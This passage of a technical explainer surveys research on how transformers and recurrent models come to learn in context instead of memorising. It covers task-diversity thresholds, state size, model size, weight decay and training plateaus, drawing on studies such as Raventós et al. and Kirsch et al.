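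The threshold depends on the network and on how it is trained. Weight decay, for example, lowers it. But the threshold hardly depended on the tasks being normally distributed. When Raventós and colleagues drew the entries of w from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, the threshold was again between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵.

### Ruling out a blurred memory

A network might store a large pool of tasks imprecisely, with each task as a small cloud instead of a point. The clouds would fill some of the gaps between tasks and improve predictions on new ones, even if the network had learned no general procedure. Raventós and colleagues built such a predictor by replacing every stored task with a normal distribution centred on it. They chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks, an advantage the transformer did not have. The transformer still did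 better with 2¹³ or more training tasks, so imprecise storage of this kind cannot explain its performance.

They also tested tasks that lie between two training tasks, rescaling the weight vectors so that those in the middle were not unusually small. The midpoint is usually far from every task in the pool, and the memorising predictor did badly there whether the pool had 2⁵, 2¹⁰ or 2¹⁵ tasks. With 2⁵ tasks, the transformer failed there in the same way. With 2¹⁰ it did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression all the way from one training task to the other.

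In a third comparison, Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of small transformers. Both models in a pair started from the same weights, but one was trained on a finite pool of tasks and the other on a new task for every sequence. Averaging two networks that work differently normally produces a poor one. When the pool had about 2¹³ tasks or more, the averaged network was almost as good as the two original models, but for smaller pools its loss was much higher. Above this threshold, then, training on a finite pool leads to much the same solution as training on unlimited tasks.

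### More dimensions

A memorising predictor needs a stored task near every new one, and the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. If two tasks count as near when each entry of w falls in the same one of four ranges, covering every combination takes 4⁸ = 65,536 tasks in 8 dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁹ in 32.

The transformer's threshold grew far more slowly. Raventós and colleagues used a larger, 12-layer model, doubled the number of examples along with the dimension, and kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The thresholds were about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension, whereas the memorising predictor moved further from it as the dimension rose. The growth looks linear, but they tested only three values of the dimension, with pool sizes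 a factor of two apart, so a somewhat different power of the dimension would also fit.

### Covering every direction

Several groups have since studied models simple enough for the result of training to be calculated. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed regression with a single attention layer that leaves out the conversion of scores into shares and has no feed-forward layer. Apart from a minor term, and with inputs scaled as above, its prediction is

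ŷ = x·Γs, where s is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples

and Γ is a matrix that training adjusts. The average s is already a noisy estimate of the task. Since y is roughly w·x, each product yᵢxᵢ tends to point in the direction of w, and the deviations cancel out over many examples. If Γ is close to the identity matrix, the layer can estimate any task.

This gives a simple reason for a threshold that grows with the dimension d. Fewer than d tasks cannot span all d directions. In a direction that no training task uses, s contains only noise during training, so the best Γ suppresses it, and the layer fails on new tasks that depend on it. Lu and colleagues calculated the gap between the errors on new tasks and on training tasks as all quantities grow large, with tasks and examples in proportion to d and training sequences in proportion to d². With long contexts and ample data, the gap for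 k tasks is proportional to 1 − k/d, the fraction of directions that the training tasks miss, and it disappears once k exceeds d. The memorising predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close the same gap.

When Lu and colleagues trained transformers with ordinary attention and feed-forward layers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, the gap also closed near k = d, or slightly below. By that rule the eight-dimensional problem would need about 8 tasks, but Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of more than 16,000. The two thresholds measure different things. Linear attention cannot compute the exponential weights of the memorising predictor, so its threshold is only the number of tasks needed to reveal every direction. The larger threshold applies to a network that could move towards the memorising predictor, and is the number of tasks above which more data no longer pushes it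 that way. Lu and colleagues also trained their transformers on far fewer sequences, 10d² (64,000 in 80 dimensions) compared with at least 128 million in the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues.

Lu and colleagues also assume that the model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences until it fits them as well as it can. As a result, the error peaks when the number of sequences equals the number of adjustable weights, about d². They do not expect this peak when every training sequence is new, as is nearly the case for language models. Some steps of their derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results.

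In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) calculated the whole course of training for a similar layer without assuming an infinitely large system. In 10 dimensions with 100 examples per sequence, training on 10 tasks brought the training error close to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. This resembles the difference below and above the threshold, but each task appeared in only one sequence, so training on 10 tasks meant fitting 110 adjustable weights to only 10 sequences. The rising error on new tasks could therefore be due to too few tasks or too little data. Bai and Huang also note that the change is not strictly a phase transition, because their systems are finite.

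With nonlinear tasks, the relevant dimension depends on the model as well as the problem. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied two models on labels that are a curved function of w·x. The first expands the input x into a fixed set of nonlinear features before attention, and the second applies attention to x directly and learns the curve afterwards. Their formulas compare the size of the task pool with the number of features for the first model and with the number of coordinates of x for the second. If x has 8 coordinates, the expansion adds 35 second-degree features, so the first model would have 43 dimensions to cover instead of 8. The first model can have lower error on training tasks when the pool is small and data are plentiful, but the second usually needs fewer training sequences. Gu and colleagues derived these results with the replica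 method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, and confirmed the predictions numerically.

If coverage matters, the number of tasks is only a rough measure of diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. In its theory, diverse tasks speed up training because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and then quickly learns how they differ. Diversity also lets the model generalise to regions that no training task could have come from. Experiments with GPT-2-type transformers agreed with both results.

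### Learning the simpler rule first

None of the linear-attention theories can explain why a network that can memorise would generalise instead. Two papers from October and November 2026 address this using models that can memorise, and both conclude that a generalising predictor takes less data to learn than a memorising one.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) uses what amounts to the urn problem with many colours. A topic is a fixed list of probabilities for V words, and a document consists of T words drawn from one topic. To memorise M topics, a model has to estimate about M × V probabilities. The generalising predictor is a version of Laplace's rule that adds one to the count of every word. A model can learn this rule by fitting a V × V table of weights that maps word counts to predictions. The size of this table doesn't depend on the number of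 topics.

In both cases, the extra loss due to limited data is about half the number of unknowns divided by the number of training words. With N documents, this gives

MV / 2NT for the memorising predictor and V² / 2NT for the generalising one

The generalising rule becomes useful after about V² / (2TG) documents, when its extra loss falls below G, the average amount by which it improves on giving every word the same probability. The memorising predictor becomes available after about MV / T documents. The generalising rule therefore comes first if M is well above V / (2G).

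In one experiment, V was 32, T was 128 and M was 512. The formula then gives a G of about 0.23, which puts the threshold at about 70 topics, well below the 512 used. The generalising rule should appear after roughly 17 documents and the memorising predictor after roughly 128. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but small transformers followed the predicted pattern. Their loss on new topics began to fall after the same amount of data regardless of the number of topics, and rose again once the number of training words reached about MV.

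Unlike the earlier thresholds, this one separates task pools for which the generalising rule appears first from those for which it doesn't. Even above it, the theory predicts that the model will memorise its training tasks once there is enough data, unless limits on its size or training prevent this. Raventós and colleagues, by contrast, saw more data strengthen generalisation above their threshold.

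A similar count for the regression problem suggests that the transformer had enough data to memorise its training tasks. A pool of 2¹⁵ tasks contains about 262,000 numbers, and the standard run provided about 2 billion labelled examples. If the theory carries over to regression, that is many times more data than an ideal learner would need to memorise the pool. Something else must then have limited the transformer, such as its capacity or the way gradient descent finds solutions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports evidence of such a limit on a related problem. When trained on more than about 2⁸ stochastic rules for generating sequences, its transformers could memorise only some of them, and a straight-line extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none if trained on more than about 5,000.

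Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, applied kernel regression to the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. Kernel regression combines a fixed set of functions and learns simple ones before complicated ones. They wrote the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. The first-degree term contains only the average of the training tasks. The third-degree term multiplies a label, an input and the query, as the linear-attention formula does, and is approximately the generalising predictor. Terms that pull the prediction towards particular stored tasks have higher degrees and are learned last, so a model on its way to memorising passes through a stage at which it generalises.

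The higher terms depend on how the pool deviates from a normal distribution, such as in its skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (the weight of extreme values). As a pool of random draws grows, it resembles a normal distribution more closely, so these terms become less useful. On this account, having many tasks helps because it brings the pool closer to a normal distribution, and a small pool should work equally well if its statistics match those of a normal distribution.

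Turnbull and Simon tested this in three dimensions with only four tasks, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction. The corners of a regular tetrahedron have these properties, for example (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A network with fixed random features and a trained output layer generalised almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not memorised them after a billion training sequences.

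They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, far below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. All pools had the same average and the same variation in every direction. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then memorised. When the kurtosis was 30% of its usual value, memorisation began later, and with no kurtosis the model kept generalising to the end of training. The two modified pools were also symmetrical, so they differed from the ordinary tasks in skewness as well as kurtosis. Comparing the modified pools with each other isolates kurtosis, and that comparison supports the theory.

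The theory is less accurate about how well a model generalises. With L examples in d dimensions, the third-degree term recovers a fraction L / (L + d + 1) of a new task on average. This fraction is 0.96 in the tetrahedron experiment, which used 96 examples. It is 0.64 with 16 examples in eight dimensions, yet the transformers of Raventós and colleagues came close to ridge regression in that setting. Turnbull and Simon suggest that networks that learn their own features acquire a helpful fifth-degree term earlier than the theory predicts. Their calculations also assume normally distributed inputs and linear tasks, and they leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to later work.

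## Model memory, model size and regularisation

The number of training tasks a network needs before it learns in context depends on the network's size as well as the data. Size can mean the number of weights, which limits what the network can store during training, or the state size, which limits how much information from earlier in the sequence it can use for its next prediction. A network with a tiny state can't learn much from the examples in its context, however many weights it has.

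### Measuring the state

Kirsch and colleagues describe the state as a bottleneck that the sequence has to pass through before the model predicts. In a recurrent network, this is the hidden vector that it carries from one item to the next, so the state size is proportional to the length of that vector. For every item it has read, a transformer instead keeps a key, which attention uses to compute its scores, and a value, which it averages. It does so in every layer. The state size is therefore proportional to

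key size × number of layers × sequence length

and it grows with every example.

The table compares an LSTM and a transformer in sizes that Kirsch and colleagues used. The LSTM carries two vectors of 256 numbers each. The transformer has four layers with eight attention heads per layer, and each head's key and value vectors have 32 numbers each. The weight counts are estimates from these sizes and assume a single-layer LSTM.

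| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 3.4 million | about 4 million |
| State after 100 examples | 2 × 256 = 512 numbers | 2 × 32 × 8 × 4 × 100 = 204,800 numbers |
| Accuracy on the 100th digit of a new task | 25% | 74% |

The transformer has slightly more weights than the LSTM but 400 times as much state. Chance accuracy is 10%, so the LSTM learned a little from its 99 examples.

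Kirsch and colleagues trained several architectures at a range of state sizes, including transformers, ordinary LSTMs, an LSTM whose memory is a matrix instead of a vector, and a grid of small LSTMs that share their weights. Enlarging this grid from 1 to 576 LSTMs multiplies the state by 576 but adds comparatively few weights. At a given state size, the architectures learned about equally well, although their numbers of weights differed markedly. State size predicted accuracy on new tasks better than the number of weights did.

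This is a correlation across architectures, and part of it may reflect how easy each network is to train. For example, Kirsch and colleagues found LSTMs with more than 256 hidden units harder to optimise. Still, the result suggests one reason why recurrent networks failed on bursty data in Stephanie Chan's study, which did not match their state size to the transformer's.

### What fits in a fixed-size state

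A fixed-size state is enough if the examples can be compressed into it without losing information needed for the prediction. For the urns, the number of draws and the number of reds are enough. Linear regression also has a compact summary, because the ridge regression formula uses the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. In eight dimensions, these contain 36 and 8 distinct numbers, and each new example only adds to their values. A state of 44 numbers is therefore enough for any number of examples, if the network stores them precisely.

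The same 44 numbers also serve the memorising predictor. It needs the squared error of each stored task w, which expands to

Σ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² = Σyⱼ² − 2w·(Xᵀy) + w·(XᵀX)w

The first term is the same for every task, so it cancels when the task weights are rescaled to add up to one. State size therefore doesn't favour either predictor in this problem. The memorising predictor needs more storage in the network's parameters, but no more state.

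Later comparisons also show that a fixed state can be enough for regression. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures on regression, classification and recall of paired symbols. All thirteen learned in context on the easiest versions of these tasks. On the hardest regression problem, two transformers and two fixed-state models, RetNet and Mamba, matched ridge regression after 31 examples. Mamba is a state-space model, a modern kind of recurrent network, and its update rule depends on the current item. Older recurrent networks sometimes did well too, but only with a few training settings.

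All four of these models quickly got worse at regression when given more than 31 examples, the most in any training sequence. The transformers did so even though their state kept growing with each example, so a model can't necessarily use a larger state.

*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) found that Mamba performed as well as a transformer on a range of in-context problems when both were trained with the same amount of compute. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) explains in theory how this can work. The trained network keeps a running estimate of the task w and corrects it as examples arrive, so it doesn't need to store the individual examples.

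Lee and colleagues gave the models a new problem in every sequence of these tests, so the models could not memorise the tasks. The results show that fixed-state models can learn in context, but not that they would if they could memorise instead. The linear attention layer of Lu and colleagues gives some evidence on finite task pools, since its average s has a fixed size. The layer generalised once the training tasks covered every direction. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that this transition also occurs when the training tasks favour some directions over others, and that its position doesn't depend on the test tasks. However, a single linear attention layer cannot represent the memorising predictor, so this work doesn't fully test whether fixed-state models learn in context when they could memorise.

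### Where a fixed state falls short

Arbitrary facts, by contrast, have no compact summary. Suppose a sequence pairs 16 symbols with values, each drawn independently from 512 possibilities. There are 512¹⁶ = 2¹⁴⁴ possible lists of values, so a model that can recall any of these lists needs at least 144 bits of state. Another 16 pairs require another 144 bits. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025) uses this kind of counting argument to prove that a fixed-state model must make errors once the possible answers outnumber its distinguishable states.

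In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how Mamba approaches this limit. Mamba converts each symbol into a short list of numbers. To store a pair of symbols, it multiplies every number in one symbol's list by every number in the other's and adds the resulting table to its state. Multiplying the state by a symbol's list then returns approximately the value stored with that symbol. The lists are too short to all be perpendicular to one another, so every other stored pair adds a small error to the result.

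For reliable recall, the required state size grows in proportion to

number of facts × log(vocabulary size)

Koren and colleagues proved that a state of this order is sufficient and necessary. Storing twice as many facts requires twice the state, while going from a thousand possible symbols to a million only doubles it. In experiments with a simplified Mamba, recall accuracy followed the predicted curve closely, but for the full model they had to fit a constant.

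Better update rules help a model use its state but don't remove the limit on recall. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives test-time training as an example, in which the state is a small model that learns from the sequence as it comes in. Such models keep improving on longer texts after Mamba has stopped, but the same limit applies to the share of a growing sequence that they can recall.

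### State size in language models

Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*, tested how state size affects performance on ordinary text. They compared normal attention with linear attention, which adds up the contributions of all earlier tokens (words or parts of words) in a table of fixed size. On sequences of 32 tokens, both had the same state size and performed equally well. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, normal attention had 256 times as much state and predicted the text better.

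They then gave both methods the same state size by restricting normal attention to a window of recent tokens. With this restriction, linear attention did better at every length. With a window of 32 tokens, normal attention's predictions stopped improving after about 100 tokens, while linear attention continued to benefit from earlier text. How a model uses its state therefore matters as well as how large it is. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) also supports this. Its method chooses among several linear rules at each step, and at every state size tested it imitated normal attention more closely than an existing fixed-state method did.

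Gelada and colleagues also enlarged the state without adding weights, using "power attention", which raises each attention score to a power p. With heads of size 64, the state is about 32 times larger than in linear attention when p = 2, and about 700 times larger when p = 3. On sequences of 65,536 tokens, power attention predicted text better than either normal or linear attention for the same amount of computing. This comes closer to changing only the state than the 2022 comparison did. But they use "in-context learning" to mean only that predictions improve later in a text, which task identification could also cause.

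Many recent language models are hybrids that combine fixed-state layers with normal attention. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training methods, describes a design with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Each linear-attention head has a state of about 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, enough for roughly 128 associations. An attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would reach that size after 64 tokens. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, a fairly small share of attention layers often works better than either type of layer alone. The attention has to reach the whole context, because *The Impossibility Triangle* shows that a hybrid whose attention covers only a fixed window still has a fixed-size state.

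In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two trained hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, read a context, then deleted either the attention memory or the recurrent state before asking a question. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64–98% of their usual accuracy at looking up items in a list or small dictionary, but they got none right with only the recurrent state. The pattern reversed for an instruction to answer in a particular language. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with only the recurrent state, but about 1% of answers were in the right language with only the attention memory.

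Deleting a memory puts a model in a condition absent from training, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested in the second.

The failure to look up items occurred even with very short lists, so a lack of space didn't cause it. Pure fixed-state models can recall some items, so a hybrid probably comes to rely on attention for recall during training because attention does it better. As of 2026, a fixed state still limits exact recall, but hybrids can largely avoid this limit by using attention, whose memory grows with the context.

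### How network size moves the threshold

A network must be large enough to represent a learning procedure, and extra weights let it do so more accurately. Raventós and colleagues found that their four-layer regression transformer stayed further from ridge regression than their eight-layer one, and they used 12 layers for 32-dimensional problems to make sure that the network could match ridge regression. But extra weights also give a network room to memorise tasks. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found a similar trade-off outside meta-training. Their small transformers extended arithmetic to new cases but failed to memorise facts, while larger ones memorised the facts but failed on the new arithmetic.

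In the regression problem, more room for memorising should raise the task-diversity threshold, and Raventós and colleagues found that it did, up to a point. Making the four-layer model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the eight-layer model wider had no visible effect.

This is puzzling given the approximate number of weights in each model. Excluding the input and output layers, the four-layer model has about 200,000 weights and the eight-layer model about 1.6 million. The larger model has eight times as many weights, and its threshold is also about eight times as high (roughly 2¹⁴·⁵ tasks instead of 2¹¹·⁵). If the threshold were proportional to the number of weights, doubling the width of the larger model would roughly quadruple its threshold.

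Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits the smaller model but not the larger one. To memorise a pool of tasks, a network needs enough capacity, and training must also reach a solution that uses it. Extra width helps only until the network has enough capacity, after which something else sets the threshold.

Finer measurements on a related problem fit this explanation. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained six-layer transformers of different widths on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. A few common tasks made up 90% of the data, and a pool of rare tasks made up the rest. For each width, they estimated how many rare tasks it took for the model's predictions on new tasks to switch from resembling those of the memorising predictor to resembling those of a general one.

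| Width | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tasks at the switch | 32 | 84 | 147 | 315 | 388 |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. The first doubling multiplied the switching point by 2.6, but the last multiplied it by only 1.2.

In this experiment, the other limit was mainly the amount of data per task, because a larger pool left less data for each rare task. Yan and colleagues also increased the rare tasks' total share of the data so that each task kept the same amount. A model of width 128 then still resembled the memorising predictor with 256 rare tasks, well past its usual switching point of 147. But the resemblance was weaker than with 64 tasks, so capacity may also have begun to matter.

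The regression threshold did not move with more training data, so data per task can't fully explain it. But Yan and colleagues compare models after a fixed number of steps, so their switching point may respond to data differently. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) propose in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* that the relative speeds of learning to memorise and to generalise matter, rather than a shortage of capacity.

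### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up. When Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay over a thousandfold range in the eight-layer model, the threshold consistently fell. This is probably because each stored task is useful in only a few sequences, whereas a general procedure is useful in all of them.

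Models with more weight decay needed fewer training tasks to start generalising, but they generalised less accurately. Above that number of tasks, their predictions were further from those of ridge regression, perhaps because a precise procedure also needs some large weights.

Transformers generalise above the threshold even without weight decay, so Raventós and colleagues suggest that training involves some implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that isn't written into the loss. This preference could come from the architecture or from how gradient descent changes the weights. One example would be the tendency to learn simpler functions first, on which Turnbull and Simon base their theory. Adding weight decay, an explicit penalty, moves the threshold in the expected direction, which makes the idea plausible but doesn't show what the implicit regularisation is.

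In the image experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, weight decay did not make memorising models generalise. They were looking for grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. With 1,024 or 16,384 training tasks, no strength of weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0 produced it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the regression result. The next pool they tried was already large enough for generalisation at the weakest setting, so weight decay could have shifted the threshold between 16,384 tasks and that larger pool without the experiment detecting it.

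The timing of weight decay may matter as well as its strength. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested whether transformers reason or memorise when weight decay is applied for only a quarter of training. Decay during the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps left accuracy on unfamiliar cases at 15%, the same as with no decay. The same amount of decay during the next 5,000 steps raised accuracy to 93%, about the same as the 91% reached with decay throughout training. These models were not learning new tasks from examples, so it remains open whether the regression threshold depends on timing in the same way.

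## Why training stalls before general learning appears

A network with enough tasks, weights and state can still fail to become a general-purpose learner if training ends too soon. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on 2¹⁶ (65,536) tasks made from pictures of clothing, its loss barely changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply.

Training loss fell slightly during this plateau as the model memorised small regularities in its training tasks. Its loss on unseen tasks rose, whether they were built from the same pictures or from another collection. Anyone who stopped the run at 30,000 steps would have concluded that the model was slowly getting worse at generalising.

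Kirsch and colleagues attribute the plateau to the width of the task distribution. With few tasks, a network can lower its loss gradually by memorising, because each fact it stores about a task helps with a noticeable share of the queries. With 65,536 tasks, such a fact helps with only one sequence in 65,536, so the network has to learn from the examples in each sequence instead. That ability is hard to acquire gradually because the network must both find an example that resembles the query and copy its label, and neither step is much use without the other. During the plateau, the gradients (which determine how training changes each weight) were tiny in every layer except the last, so the model stayed close to its random starting point.

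### Too many tasks for the training budget

Kirsch and colleagues then varied the number of tasks and the batch size (the number of sequences per training step) and recorded the state of each run after 50,000 steps. Models memorised when there were too few tasks and generalised when there were more, if the batches were large enough. Adding still more tasks left runs stuck on the plateau, and larger batches raised the number of tasks at which this happened.

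More tasks do not always make general learning more likely. The number of tasks must reach the task-diversity threshold, but the plateau gets longer as that number grows, so a fixed training budget also sets a maximum. A plateau of 35,000 steps uses 70% of a 50,000-step budget.

However, the maximum depends on the training budget. Kirsch and colleagues expect that some of the stalled runs would have generalised or memorised with more steps, but at step 50,000 those runs look the same as runs that would never learn.

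### Larger batches and larger updates

The length L of the plateau fell with the batch size B according to a power law, L ∝ B⁻ᵃ, so the total number of sequences processed on the plateau, L × B, is proportional to B¹⁻ᵃ. Kirsch and colleagues found that this total rose with the batch size, so a must be less than 1. If a were 0.5, for example, a batch four times as large would halve the number of steps but double the number of sequences. Larger batches therefore save time only if the hardware can process the extra sequences in parallel.

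Larger batches help by averaging out noise in the gradient, but noise is probably not the whole explanation. Kirsch and colleagues compared runs with and without a plateau and found only marginal differences in how well the gradients of successive steps agreed in direction. The gradients differed more in size and were about half as large on the plateau.

Small gradients should not matter much to Adam, the optimiser that they used, because it rescales the update for each weight:

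update = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a steady gradient much larger than ε, the fraction is close to 1 whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient is a tenth of ε, the fraction is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the weight barely moves. Making ε ten times smaller would raise the fraction to 0.5.

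Many gradients on the plateau were small enough for ε to shrink their updates in this way. A smaller ε cut the length of the plateau by more than half but made training somewhat unstable. Kirsch and colleagues also used only the sign of the averaged gradient, which gives every weight an update of the same size. This shortened the plateau even further and was more stable.

### A fixed labelling for part of each batch

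The most effective change was to the data. Normally, every task has its own random permutation of the labels. Kirsch and colleagues instead used one fixed permutation for part of each batch, so that in those sequences a given label always stood for the same type of clothing. As they increased this share, the plateau shrank until the loss fell smoothly. General learning followed memorisation even when most of the data used the fixed permutation.

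Suppose that 90% of the sequences use the fixed labels. A model that recognises the type of clothing but ignores the examples can give the usual label a probability of 0.91, which lowers its loss from 2.30 to 0.50 per query. It needs the examples only to reduce the remaining 0.50. This is the most that memorisation could lower the loss, since the random projections make the clothing hard to recognise. Kirsch and colleagues used a 90% share in some of their largest experiments, with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) tasks. One of these experiments produced the transformer that trained on digits and could then learn to classify clothing.

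It is surprising that some memorisable data helps, because in the theory of Musat and colleagues, memorised associations weaken the training signal for copying from the context. The signal shrinks to the share of queries that memory gets wrong, which would be 9% here. Both results can hold if easy data strengthen the signal early in training and weaken it later, once the model has memorised the answers. Kirsch and colleagues did not establish how memorising leads to general learning and called for further work.

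### What changes while the loss is flat

Later work found that a model can make progress while its loss barely falls. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly fell, but a growing share of the attention went to the right numbers. Multiplying the attention on those numbers by ten from the start made the model learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. A model that started with fully trained attention weights had no real plateau, but starting with fully trained feed-forward layers made little difference.

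*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) explains why attention is slow to learn. In the paper's simplest problem, the answer depends on only one of T items in the sequence. Attention is spread evenly at first, so the relevant item gets only 1/T of it, and the model's other weights learn slowly from that item. Attention gets almost no training signal until those weights have learned something. After that, each improves the other and the loss drops suddenly. The length of the plateau before this drop grows roughly in proportion to T√d, where d is the dimension of the items.

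The theory also covers a bias similar to the fixed labelling. If the relevant item is the same one in a fraction p of the sequences, the length of the plateau is multiplied by about

1 / √( p²d + (1 − p)² )

With d = 64, this is 0.83 for p = 0.1 and 0.25 for p = 0.5. The model quickly learns to handle the repeated item. This draws attention to the right position, which speeds up learning for all other items. The plateau is also shorter on test data without the repeated item.

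Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers on in-context recall of paired symbols. Querying two of the symbols more often than the rest made recall appear up to twice as fast. Repeating the queried symbol within a sequence, a form of burstiness, made recall appear up to four times as fast. But with too much repetition, the transformers learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner in the sequence, that failed on ordinary test data.

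Other theories attribute the plateau to the shape of the loss. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that training can stall at partial solutions that use fewer of the preceding symbols than the full solution, because the gradient there is nearly zero. For a simplified transformer, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* calculates that the loss is flat around the starting point of training, then drops steeply at the edge of that region.

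### Whether memorised content matters

Easy data could help because the model learns something reusable from it, or only because it produces larger gradients. Experiments with repeated data favour the gradient explanation. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) mixed a small, frequently repeated set of examples with ordinary ones, much as Kirsch and colleagues had mixed fixed and random labellings. Transformers trained this way learned to solve three mathematical problems faster, including finding greatest common divisors.

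*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar speed-up in several problems, including in-context linear regression, and examines the cause mainly in parity problems. In one, the input has 20 entries of +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them. A small network needed about 1,500 steps with 2¹⁴ examples and more than 2,000 with all 2²⁰ possible inputs. Both runs used their full data set at every step, so neither had noise from sampling batches.

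Liu and colleagues then trained the network on the small set with random labels before switching to the full set with correct labels. The speed-up was comparable, although the network had learned nothing about the problem from the random labels. They attribute the speed-up to chance correlations, which are stronger in small samples and make the output layer grow quickly. A larger output layer passes larger gradients back to the earlier layers, where the useful features form. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers shrank or removed the advantage of small data sets, as this explanation predicts.

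This fits the observation that gradients on the plateau were tiny outside the last layer. It suggests that the fixed labelling helped Kirsch's transformer by making the layers' weights grow, regardless of what the labels were. That is an extrapolation, since the random-label results come from parity, a curve-fitting problem and modular addition. The evidence from in-context regression is that larger starting weights in the attention layers narrowed the gap between small and large data sets.

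A curriculum changes the data during training, so it can use easy data while they help and then remove them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that parity problems were slowest to learn when no example was repeated. Transformers learned them efficiently when training began with a tenth of the data and later switched to the full set. In *Voltic* (2026), a warm-up on simple recall improved a transformer's accuracy on harder in-context recall in every paired comparison with the same number of updates. The warm-up also changed where the items and queries appeared, so the experiment doesn't identify what helped.

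### Mixing different kinds of problem

Plateaus can also become much shorter when there is nothing to memorise. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on up to six kinds of function at once, such as linear and quadratic ones. In the regression problems, they drew a new function for every sequence, so a model could not store a list of tasks. The table gives the average number of steps before the model left the plateau.

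| Kinds of function trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

With six kinds of function in training, the model left the plateau after about 19 times fewer steps than with linear regression alone. The batch size stayed the same, so only a sixth of the sequences were linear regression, and the model needed about 110 times fewer of them.

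This seems to contradict the finding that more tasks lengthen the plateau, but the two studies added tasks in different ways. Kirsch and colleagues added more tasks of the same kind, which made memorising harder. Kim and colleagues added new kinds of task and left the range of functions within each kind unchanged.

During the plateau, their models used the examples only to recognise the kind of function, then gave the best answer possible without using any other information from the examples. For the parity of two unknown entries, this strategy gives 55% accuracy, which is what the models scored.

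Kim and colleagues propose that the six problems share a structure that is hard to learn, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier. The easiest problem does not seem to act as a stepping stone for the others, because it took 9,700 steps when trained alone, far more than any problem needed in the full mixture. A model that had just left the plateau on one problem usually learned another with a shorter plateau, which supports the idea of a shared structure. Training first on a retrieval problem that an induction head can solve did not help much, so the shared structure must be more than an induction head, but Kim and colleagues could not say what it is. A problem based on random automata was an exception to the general pattern, because it shortened the plateaus of the others but its own did not get shorter.

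### The conjecture about natural language

In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues hypothesised that many natural kinds of data, including language, contain parts that are easy to memorise and that lead to general learning. Later work supports only parts of this hypothesis.

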